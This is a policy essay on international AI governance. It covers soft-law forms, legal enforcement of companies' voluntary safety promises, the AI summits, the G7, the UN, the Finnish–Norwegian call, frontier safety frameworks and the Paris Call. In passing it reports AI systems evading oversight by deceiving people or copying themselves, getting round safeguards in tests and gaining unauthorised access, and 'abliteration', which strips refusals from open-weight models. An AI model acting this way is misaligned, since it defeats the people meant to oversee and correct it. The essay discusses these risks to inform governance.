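Almost no international texts on AI are legally binding, so governments usually care more about how much political weight a text carries. No rule ranks the different forms of text by political weight, so the order below is a judgement based on who has endorsed a text and how hard it would be for them to disown it.

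| Form | Who stands behind it | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statement | Heads of state or government, who can direct every ministry | G7 leaders on the Hiroshima AI Process, October 2023 | Often very general, and a new leader may lose interest |
| Ministerial declaration | Ministers for one field | The Trento declaration, March 2024 | Finance, defence or trade ministries may feel no need to follow it |
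| Chair's statement | The country in the chair | The G7 digital ministers' meeting, October 2026 | Other participants can treat it as the chair's own summary |
| Open call | Whoever chooses to sign | The Rome Call for AI Ethics, 2020 | Signing costs little, and the main developers may stay away |

The law on who can bind a state gives some support to the top of this ranking. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can speak for their states without special authorisation, while a digital minister normally cannot. The lower half is based on diplomatic practice. A chair's statement often means that participants could not agree on a common text or did not try to.

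The form of a text gives only a first guess at how far it binds anyone. The Christchurch Call on terrorist content online is an open call, yet it has more weight than most ministerial declarations because national leaders and large technology companies joined it. Content also matters. A ministerial declaration with a date and a named office is more useful than a leaders' statement that welcomes progress, because journalists and other governments can ask what happened on that date.

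### When a company's voluntary promise has legal consequences

None of this applies to companies. The International Law Commission's drafting committee avoided the phrase "other entities" in its definition because it might have covered private bodies. A developer that endorses the G7 code owes the G7 governments nothing under international law, but ordinary national law applies to what it tells customers, investors or public buyers about its practices.

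Regulators have already used laws on deceptive statements against companies selling AI, and injured people have sued AI companies for negligence. However, no public case appears to have depended on a developer's failure to follow the G7 code or a summit pledge, so every legal route described below remains untested for that type of promise.

**Deceptive statements to consumers.** Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, asks whether a claim is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and whether it matters to their choices. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a human lawyer. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had claimed 98 per cent accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written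 text. The FTC alleged that the figure was 53 per cent on general writing.

Privacy law offers a closer precedent for voluntary codes. American companies could choose whether to join Safe Harbor, a framework for handling Europeans' personal data, but the FTC treated false claims about following it as illegal deception. In 2011 the FTC accused Google of breaking the framework's rules when launching its social network, Buzz, and Google settled.

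The same reasoning could apply to a developer that advertises independent testing before every release and then skips it. A vague statement such as "we take safety seriously" would be much harder to challenge. Even a precise promise might not be found to matter to consumers, because someone choosing a chatbot to plan a holiday may not care how its developer tests whether it would help someone make bioweapons. The people most at risk if that testing fails may never have been customers. Enforcement also depends on who runs the FTC, which in December 2025 set aside a year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service.

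Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct it has publicly claimed to be bound by. The directive requires a commitment that is "not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified", and the breach must be likely to affect an average consumer's decision. Falsely claiming to have signed a code is always unfair. Much of the G7 code would fail the firmness test because it uses words such as "should" and "where appropriate", although a company could pass the test by restating an action in firmer words on its own website. National authorities have applied unfair-practices law to AI. In 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek over its warnings about false answers, and closed it after the company offered changes.

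**Statements to investors.** A company that misleads investors can face action by regulators and private lawsuits, and in the United States the basic fraud rules also cover companies not listed on a stock exchange. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. Those cases concerned claims about what the technology did, and promises of good conduct are harder to enforce. In 2017 a US appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by publishing an ethics code that its chief executive then violated, because such codes are "inherently aspirational". A developer that falsely told investors it had completed a specific safety test would have a weaker defence.

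**Contracts and procurement.** A voluntary code becomes binding on a supplier if a contract requires the supplier to follow it. The buyer can then demand performance or damages, though outsiders usually cannot. Governments are well placed to require this because they buy a lot of software. In the United States, a supplier that knowingly makes false statements to get paid may also have to pay several times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. Using the Act to enforce AI safety promises is still a proposal. It would work much better with a detailed contract clause than with a general reference to the G7 code, which could leave the parties arguing for years about what "appropriate" testing meant.

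**Negligence.** Someone harmed by an AI system may sue, arguing that the developer did not take reasonable care. Courts often look at what others in the industry do, and a widely endorsed code is evidence of that, but neither is conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs had them. By the same logic, a developer could follow the G7 code and still be negligent. A developer that departed from the code could also win, for example by showing that its own method was just as safe.

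AI companies already face negligence claims. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character Technologies, whose chatbot he had used heavily. A federal judge let most of the claims go ahead in 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided what care a chatbot developer owes its users, or whether an international code helps to define it. A claimant relying on a code would also have to prove that the company's broken promise caused the harm, which may be very difficult when the promise was to write a report or share information.

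Under all these routes, a company that promises something precise takes on more legal risk than one that promises nothing, so its lawyers have good reason to ask for vaguer wording. Statutes that require developers to publish safety policies and follow them reduce this problem, because developers can no longer stay silent.

### Is "soft law" a contradiction in terms?

Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether "soft law" is a sensible name for texts like these. Prosper Weil, a French international lawyer, objected in *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?* (1983) that a commitment below the legal threshold is not law. He worried that if lawyers treated obligation as a matter of degree, states would no longer know what they had agreed to, and powerful states could present their preferences as rules for everyone. Jan Klabbers also rejected the category in *The Redundancy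 of Soft Law* (1996), arguing that law can be vague or precise, important or trivial, but not more or less binding. In his view, courts faced with a supposedly soft text end up treating it as ordinary law or as no law at all, so the extra category is redundant.

The best-known reply comes from political science. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal break "hardness" into three parts: how binding a commitment is, how precise it is, and whether an outside body can interpret and enforce it. An arrangement is soft if it is weak on any of them. On this view, a binding treaty full of phrases like "where appropriate" may constrain governments less than a precise voluntary standard with regular inspections. Abbott and Snidal argue that states choose softer forms partly because they are faster, more flexible and take away less sovereignty.

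Klabbers is more persuasive on the narrow question of what a judge must decide. In both *Aegean Sea* and *Qatar v. Bahrain*, the court asked whether the parties had made the binding commitment the claimant alleged, and a finding that it was partly binding would not have answered that question. But many legal effects do not depend on whether a text is binding. The EU directive on unfair practices attaches consequences to codes it accepts as voluntary, and the FTC did much the same with Safe Harbor. The International Law Commission had a similar argument in 2026, when some members found it paradoxical to discuss the legal implications of non-binding agreements and others replied that such agreements do not exist in a legal vacuum.

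The term "soft law" is useful as long as nobody takes the word "law" as proof of an obligation. Habuka and Socol de la Osa use it this way, for guidelines that may help companies manage risk but carry no guarantee that anyone will follow them. The danger Weil described is more serious when a government or company calls a text "soft law" to suggest that it has accepted a duty, then relies on the word "soft" when asked to fulfil it.

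## Choosing who signs: the G7, the AI summits and the United Nations

A small group of like-minded governments can usually agree on more detail than a large one, because each extra government can object to a sentence that the others would accept. But a small group may leave out countries with important AI developers, whereas a large one can include rivals such as the United States and China.

Political scientists describe the choice of who signs as a trade-off between depth and breadth. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom measure an agreement's depth by how far states must depart from what they would have done without it. In a group that works by consensus, the least willing member determines how deep the agreement can be.

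Suppose ten governments are negotiating how long a developer should wait between reporting its test results and releasing a model. Eight would accept up to 60 days, one would accept up to 14, and one refuses any wait. No waiting period is acceptable to all ten, but nine can agree on 14 days and eight can agree on 60. If the country that refuses is home to half the world's frontier developers, a 60-day agreement would leave out half the developers it was meant to cover. The developers it did cover would also complain that their rivals could release sooner.

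### The four AI summits

Since 2023, governments have tried several sizes of group at the AI summits.

| Text | Main promises | Who signed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Study frontier AI risks together, support a research network and meet again | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia and most developing countries, which Britain did not invite |
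| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Cooperate on safety, innovation and inclusion, and link national AI safety institutes | The G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU | China, among others |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Work out when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks | 27 countries and the EU | China, which attended the meeting |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Widen access to AI, and study its effects on work and energy use | About 60 countries, including China and India, with the EU and the African Union | The United States and the United Kingdom |
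| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Share AI's benefits through voluntary projects | 88 countries and international organisations by 21 February, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China | None of the leading AI powers |

Britain's main achievement at Bletchley was to get American and Chinese officials to endorse the same declaration. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted its call to "understand and collectively manage potential risks". Quartz reported that the summit also produced a deal to test companies' models before release and an agreement to set up an expert panel inspired by the UN's panel on climate change.

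China joined the declaration but not the testing deal, which a smaller group of governments made with the companies. The expert panel kept a wide membership, including a Chinese representative, and produced the International AI Safety Report. This division makes sense because a government gives up much less by letting its scientists review evidence with a rival's scientists than by letting the rival examine its companies' unreleased models.

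In Seoul the hosts again used groups of different sizes. The smallest group, the ten countries and the EU in the leaders' session, also issued a statement of intent on safety science, which led to a network of government testing bodies in November 2024. The network's members soon tried out joint tests on a published model. The statement has therefore had more practical follow-up than most summit texts.

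The wider ministerial statement contains the most specific passage on danger in any of the summit texts. Ministers said that severe risks could arise if a model gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. They planned to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit. Companies made their own safety pledges the same week. South Korea's science minister, quoted by the UK government, summed up the shared goals as "safety, innovation and inclusion".

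China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign. The sharper wording therefore fits the idea that smaller groups can make deeper commitments, although China's absence from the signatories may not have been the cause. Officials had also done six more months of work by then, and the 27 countries that signed were not a small group.

The French hosts then shifted the focus in their Paris statement to access to AI, open and ethical development, jobs and energy. The statement contained none of the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. The Norwegian government's *Cabinet minister Karianne Tung attends summit on artificial intelligence in Paris* lists the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, among the participants. He used his speech to warn against heavy regulation, and the United States did not sign. The United Kingdom refused for nearly the opposite reason, arguing that the statement lacked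 practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. About 30 more countries signed the Paris statement than the Bletchley one, but it lacked the two governments that had done most to set up testing of frontier models.

The United States and the United Kingdom, which had not signed the Paris statement, both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did China. The declaration covers seven themes, including secure and trusted AI. On security, it mainly recognises voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. Its practical projects, all voluntary, include a shared collection of tools and benchmarks and a charter on spreading access to AI. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States could still endorse the declaration because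 it required no concessions.

Developing countries might fairly object to treating New Delhi as a weak version of Bletchley. Many of them worry more about having no access to AI than about losing control of it, and the 2026 declaration reflects that. But it contains less than the Seoul ministerial statement of 2024 about what a developer must do before releasing a dangerous model.

### The G7's texts in 2026

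The G7 has had the same members throughout, so group size cannot explain any change in its wording. In October 2023 its leaders spoke of both the promise of advanced AI and the need to protect "the rule of law and democratic values". They usually described the goal as "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. In December 2025, the G7 industry and digital ministers meeting in Montreal described their shared priorities as "economic competitiveness and prosperity".

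In their declaration of 29 May 2026, the G7 digital ministers aimed for "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" and wanted "a pro-innovation approach" to risk. The declaration uses the word "safe" only in connection with children online. It mentions human rights in the part on children but not in the part on AI, and it does not mention democracy.

The ministers still named some serious dangers, including design flaws, cybersecurity weaknesses, and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They left out nuclear risks, which the 2023 code lists with the other weapons risks, and did not explain why. They also left out self-replicating models and discrimination. A short declaration cannot repeat the whole code, so no single omission proves much, but together the omissions suggest a narrower concern with security.

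The ministers planned to start discussions on making risk assessments easier to compare. They would hold these with the network of testing bodies that grew out of the Seoul summit, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. National experts would also keep sharing methods for detecting AI-generated content. The declaration sets no date for results from either effort.

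Three weeks later the leaders met at Evian. French President Emmanuel Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously. They covered subjects from cancer to drug trafficking, but none was about AI. Frontier models got a single paragraph, in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), an economic text that Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported. In that paragraph the leaders took three steps:

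- They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, including in finance, and to consider jobs and productivity.
- They asked the G7's cyber expert group to improve information sharing and identify good practice, "as appropriate".
- They encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and existing G7 groups.

All of these tasks fall to officials. In 2023 the leaders called on developers to commit to a code, but at Evian they made no written requests of the companies, even though the heads of several were present.

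The leaders' discussions seem to have gone further than the text. Macron said they had agreed to build a platform where democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information on security, partly to keep such models away from authoritarian regimes. According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the leaders also discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which Bitter describes as a US-led coalition. Such a scheme could give a small group something to offer, since a government might accept stricter rules in return for access to the best American models. It would also give the United States much control over who counts as trusted.

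Some members were uneasy about that dependence, which suggests that even seven wealthy democracies can disagree about who should control the technology. ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reported that Canada had just announced a plan to help middle powers build alternatives to the largest AI companies. The meeting included the heads of smaller developers from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom.

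France issued a chair's statement after the digital ministers' meeting on 20 October. The statement names loss of control as a risk, which May's list did not. According to 春夏冬, it also describes the risks as inherently global and refers to a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. France stressed that the G7 had a "unique role" in coordinating like-minded countries.

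The high-level group that ministers considered at that meeting, but did not create, would connect four existing G7 channels, including during a serious and fast-moving incident. The statement lists these channels, which are split between digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign ministries. Without the group, officials in all four might work separately on the same problem, for example if a model began attacking banks. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported in September that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had also raised the idea of a new AI safety organisation with international counterparts.

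Of the three texts, the October one is closest to the concerns behind the 2023 code, but it is also the weakest in form because it is a chair's statement. The G7's small size made detailed agreement possible in 2023, but the group has not reached any in 2026.

### The Friends Group

Because the G7's membership is narrow, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 to let other countries support the work without joining the G7. The group began with 49 countries and regions. By August 2026, 春夏冬 reports, it had grown to 69 countries and the EU, about ten times as many members as the G7. A separate Partners' Community of companies and other organisations had 52 members by October.

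Members join the group by expressing support for the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process. They can take part in meetings and training, but they are not required to make domestic developers follow the code, and they have no vote on its wording. The group is therefore easy to join, and the G7 can enlarge it without renegotiating or weakening the code.

Marte Ingul's speech *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) gives some idea of what a country outside the G7 hopes to gain. Ingul, a state secretary in Norway's digital ministry, addressed the group's second in-person meeting in Japan in March. Much of the speech was about criminals using AI to defraud people across borders, and Ingul argued that the platforms carrying the fraud should share responsibility for stopping it. Norway also offered its experience with a regulatory "sandbox", in which innovators test real AI systems under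 the supervision of the data protection authority, which publishes the lessons.

The group is a good place to exchange lessons like these, but the G7 code's list of hazards does not name fraud, and Norway cannot add it. "Principles without implementation are decoration," Ingul told the meeting, and asked for common tools, honest accounts of failures and "mutual accountability". Mutual accountability would require members to answer to each other for something specific, which the group does not currently require.

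Japan wants still more governments to support the code. At the Paris ministerial meeting in May, its state minister, Noriko Horiuchi, called for more developing countries to join, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). 春夏冬 cautions, probably rightly, that a longer list will not by itself lead more organisations to report on how they apply the code. Support from 70 governments makes the code look less like a private arrangement among rich countries and may help the same ideas spread into national laws. But most of those governments have no frontier developer to influence, and China, which has several, has not joined.

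### The United Nations

All 193 UN member states have a seat and a vote in the General Assembly. On 21 March 2024 the assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems for sustainable development. The United States drafted the resolution, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. No country asked for a vote.

The resolution is firmer than the G7 code in one place, where it calls on states and others to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. So a wide group can produce firmer text than a small one, particularly when the text restates a duty that states already have. But the resolution excludes military AI, sets out no tests for frontier models and, like nearly all of the assembly's resolutions, does not bind states. In July 2024 the assembly also adopted a Chinese resolution,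 co-sponsored by the United States, on helping countries build their AI skills and infrastructure. The two rivals were willing to support each other's resolutions, neither of which restricted what their own companies could build.

The United Nations traces its current work on AI governance to the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, both from September 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly used the mandate from these agreements to create a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual summary of the evidence without recommending particular policies. At the Global Dialogue, which the assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, governments and others discuss AI, and the co-chairs summarise the discussion. Neither body can set rules, and both deal only with civilian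 AI.

The United States opposed even this panel. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel started work anyway and warned in June that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", which is close to what governments had said at Bletchley. A system for inspecting frontier models could not go ahead over American objections in the same way, because most of the models it would need to inspect are American.

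The Security Council has much stronger powers. Under the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the council's decisions, so it could in theory impose an obligation on every country at once. However, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a resolution. A binding decision on frontier models would therefore need both the United States and China to agree or at least abstain. The council's meetings on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025 produced no resolution, and in the 2025 debate the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. The council met on AI again on 23 September 2026.

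### The Finnish–Norwegian call

Two days before that meeting, Finland and Norway published the text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It begins with recent cases of AI systems getting round safeguards in tests and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. Its signatories then ask three groups to act:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
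2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

These requests are more demanding than anything in the Paris or New Delhi texts. However, "mandatory" is an odd word for a request to companies, since only a government can make a test compulsory, and the signatories do not promise to pass such a law. The request to UN members is also cautious, since they can "explore" an institution for years without creating one.

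*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reported 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, and both the president and the prime minister signed for Finland. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the total at 21 countries and the Commission. The signatories came from every inhabited continent except South America, and included the leaders of Kenya, Singapore and South Africa and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

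Canada and Germany signed at the launch, but the other G7 countries (France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) did not. China and India did not sign either. Canada also backed a later text, the Paris Call of November 2026 (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

The call has a medium-sized, varied group of endorsers and makes fairly specific requests, so it doesn't fit neatly into a choice between a small group with deep commitments and a large group with shallow ones. Its main weakness is that the governments asking for mandatory tests mostly cannot impose them in the countries where companies develop the leading models. These governments, particularly the EU, do have some influence as customers and as regulators of their own markets. The countries that matter most could still endorse the call, but it gives them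 no reason to.

### China's proposals and the G7's legitimacy

China has made its own proposals for who should write the rules. In October 2023, twelve days before the G7 published its code, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and supports discussion of an international body under the UN. It opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

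The Chinese texts also support risk assessment and human control, so the two sides disagree less about general principles than about who should decide. China sees the G7 as a group of rich American allies that writes standards in private and then invites everyone else to support them.

Many people with no sympathy for Beijing share part of this objection. The G7 countries have about a tenth of the world's population. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN's advisory body on AI, looked at seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD Principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. Only the G7 members had taken part in all seven, and 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, had taken part in none. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a statement by former presidents and prime ministers,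 Nobel prize winners and AI experts, addressed its demands to "governments worldwide".

People outside the G7 also have a direct interest in its decisions, because they use the same models and a cyberattack or an engineered disease would not stop at the G7's borders. When Anthropic shut down two models worldwide on US orders in June 2026, most of its customers' governments had no say. Bitter argues that the G7's framework excludes China and so leaves its claim to universal legitimacy unresolved.

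Defenders of the G7 can reply that it never claimed to legislate for the world, and that governments do not need the General Assembly's permission to ask their own companies to test dangerous products. Macron describes the group's members as "liberal democracies with developed economies", and on this view shared political values make it easier to exchange sensitive information. The Friends Group and the guests at G7 meetings let others contribute. Waiting for 193 governments to agree would leave the companies without common guidance.

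This reply works for the 2023 code as guidance to companies in G7 countries, but less well when the same governments present the code as a shared global foundation. Countries that had no part in drafting a text have little reason to feel responsible for it. The consultation is also selective. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the discussion on children online at the digital ministers' meeting in October, but not the one on frontier AI.

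China's proposed alternative, an organisation based in Shanghai, would from the start raise the same doubts about China that the G7 raises about the United States. A UN body would have a stronger claim to speak for everyone, but giving countries equal votes would not guarantee that the developers' home governments cooperated. Worldwide rules require both legitimacy and control over the companies, and no group currently has both.

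### Getting more from a given group

Drafters can start by identifying the companies whose conduct should change and the governments that can influence them. The number of signatories is a poor guide to whether a commitment will work. A pledge among allies to share incident reports can do some good with five members. If a limit on releasing dangerous models is meant to cover all the leading developers, it needs at least the United States and China.

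In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue for starting with the states most willing to cooperate and admitting others later. Early members can set a demanding standard that newcomers must accept, whereas a group that starts with everyone tends to stay near the level of its most reluctant members. For AI, this would favour a few governments agreeing on a detailed text, with an open invitation for others to join on the same terms. The risk is that the country with the leading developers is not among them and sees the agreement as an attempt to hold it back.

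Michael Gilligan showed in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off arises when every member has to adopt the same policy. If members can accept different levels of obligation, a reluctant newcomer doesn't have to weaken what the others have promised. In an AI declaration, all participants could agree to report serious incidents, while those with frontier developers could also agree to independent evaluation before release. Britain did something similar at Bletchley by separating the declaration from the testing deal.

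Having few signatories does not guarantee a deep commitment either. In November 2026 the AI ministers of Britain and Norway, two close allies, signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). It is clearer than most texts with more signatories, because it names the agencies that would work together, including the two countries' AI security bodies, and expressly creates no rights or obligations. But the ministers only "committed to explore" the areas they listed, and set no deadlines.

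The case for including rivals is strongest where each side would be safer if the other behaved more carefully. FIIA, a Finnish foreign policy institute, argues that reducing risks to both sides is a practical place for the great powers to start on AI safety. The United States and China could see the benefit of a warning when a model escapes its developer's control without trusting each other's intentions. They could begin by naming a contact in each government and agreeing on which incidents to report.

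The G7 could help to arrange talks with China on frontier AI without admitting it as a member. On 11 June 2026, before the Evian summit, the G7 held a video conference with China on global economic imbalances, which Macron described as the first of its kind in more than 20 years. The leaders thought the imbalances were serious enough to need China in the discussion, but they have not yet held a similar meeting on frontier AI.

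## Writing company promises that can be checked

Governments issued the summit declarations and the G7 code. AI companies made promises in their own names in Seoul in 2024, New Delhi in February 2026 and Paris in November 2026. A named company is easier to hold to account because journalists, employees and regulators know whom to ask, though they also need to know what it promised.

### The Seoul commitments

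On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists them. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu.ai (China). Zhipu.ai signed even though the Chinese government did not join the ministers' statement that same week. More organisations, including the chipmaker Nvidia, had joined the commitments by February 2025.

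The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes:

1. **Managing risk (paragraphs I to V).** Companies assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, set limits on those risks, and plan what to do when a model reaches a limit.
2. **Accountability (paragraph VI).** Companies assign people and resources to keeping these promises.
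3. **Transparency (paragraphs VII and VIII).** Companies publish how they are carrying out the promises and explain what part outsiders play in checking them. They can hold back details that would increase risk, or commercial secrets whose disclosure would do more harm than good.

The most original part is paragraph II, which has no equivalent in the G7 code. Each company must set thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduces it. The company should explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models are getting. According to a closing note, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

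Under Paragraph IV, a company may carry on developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, praised this promise in particular when the UK government announced the commitments, but added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

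The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. This is the easiest Seoul promise to check, because anyone could look for the document after the summit. Several companies missed the deadline.

The promise to stop is much harder to check, because each company sets its own threshold and then judges whether its model has crossed it. One company's limit might be a model that helps a beginner make a known pathogen, while another's might be a model that helps an expert invent a new one. With the same model, the first company might have to stop while the second could release it, and both would be keeping the promise. Governments and other "trusted actors" are supposed to have input on the thresholds, but only "as appropriate".

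### One framework, from threshold to response

The documents that companies published under this promise are usually called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had both adopted one in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first a few days before the Seoul summit. The Seoul commitments created an expectation that other companies would do the same. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, links to later frameworks from Amazon, IBM, Nvidia, Samsung and xAI, although xAI's was still a draft.

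In the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For each, it defines a "High" and a "Critical" level of capability.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives "novices" (people with only a basic technical background) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

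OpenAI first runs automated tests that it can easily repeat on each new model. If the results suggest that a model may be near a threshold, it follows up with slower work, such as expert red-teaming or trials with human participants. The tests have to bring out the model's full abilities, because weaker testing can make a dangerous model look safe. METR lists this requirement as a common element of the frameworks.

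An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it and must protect its weights. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and the 2025 edition commits it to halt further development until it has determined what safeguards would be adequate.

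OpenAI followed these steps in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the model as High capability anyway. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, ran automated monitors over conversations about biology, and planned to act against accounts that misused it. Under a vaguer framework, staff who wanted those safeguards would have had much less to cite in support of them.

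However, everyone who makes decisions in this process works for OpenAI or sits on its board. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. The Seoul promise not to deploy has no exception for competition, but the Seoul text lets companies' approaches "evolve" if they publish their reasons, so OpenAI could argue that its exception is consistent with what it signed.

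### New Delhi: usage data and languages

On 19 February 2026 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two promises by companies at the New Delhi summit. The first is to work together to "generate evidence that supports policymaking", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’*. The evidence would come from "anonymised and aggregated insights" into how people use AI, according to LatestLY's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. It is meant to help governments with questions such as the effect on jobs. The second commitment is to evaluate models in more languages and local settings.

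Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called these "a pair of safety commitments", which overstates them. Testing in more languages can help safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. But as the minister described them, neither commitment would require a company to set a threshold, delay a release or let in an outside evaluator.

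It is also hard to tell whom the promises bind. In Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, Vaishnaw named only Indian participants: Sarvam, Soket, "Bharatjan" (probably BharatGen) and "Yani" (probably Gnani.ai). He called the foreign companies only "leading frontier AI companies", so a researcher who wanted the promised data would not know from this article which of them to ask.

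### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, some of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed jointly. The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Paris Call names and builds on the Hiroshima AI Process, the Seoul commitments and the Finnish–Norwegian call.

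Five of its provisions matter most for company conduct.

Developers "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". This is the text's firmest promise about information, and it is not qualified by "where appropriate". But it sets no deadline, so a company could disclose a known risk months after releasing the model.

Developers promise to "support" evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators", but only where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence repeats "as appropriate" and adds that the support should be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could therefore claim to keep the promise without changing anything, even if it currently gives evaluators only a few days of access or none at all.

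**Shutdown.** Under the Paris Call, developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. Covering internal use is an advance, since a model can cause trouble inside a company before any customer sees it. But the Paris Call does not specify when anyone should use these mechanisms, whereas at Seoul companies promised to stop in certain circumstances. "Within their control" also excludes copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For these models, developers only "acknowledge" the danger that people will remove safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", a way of editing a model so that it no longer refuses requests.

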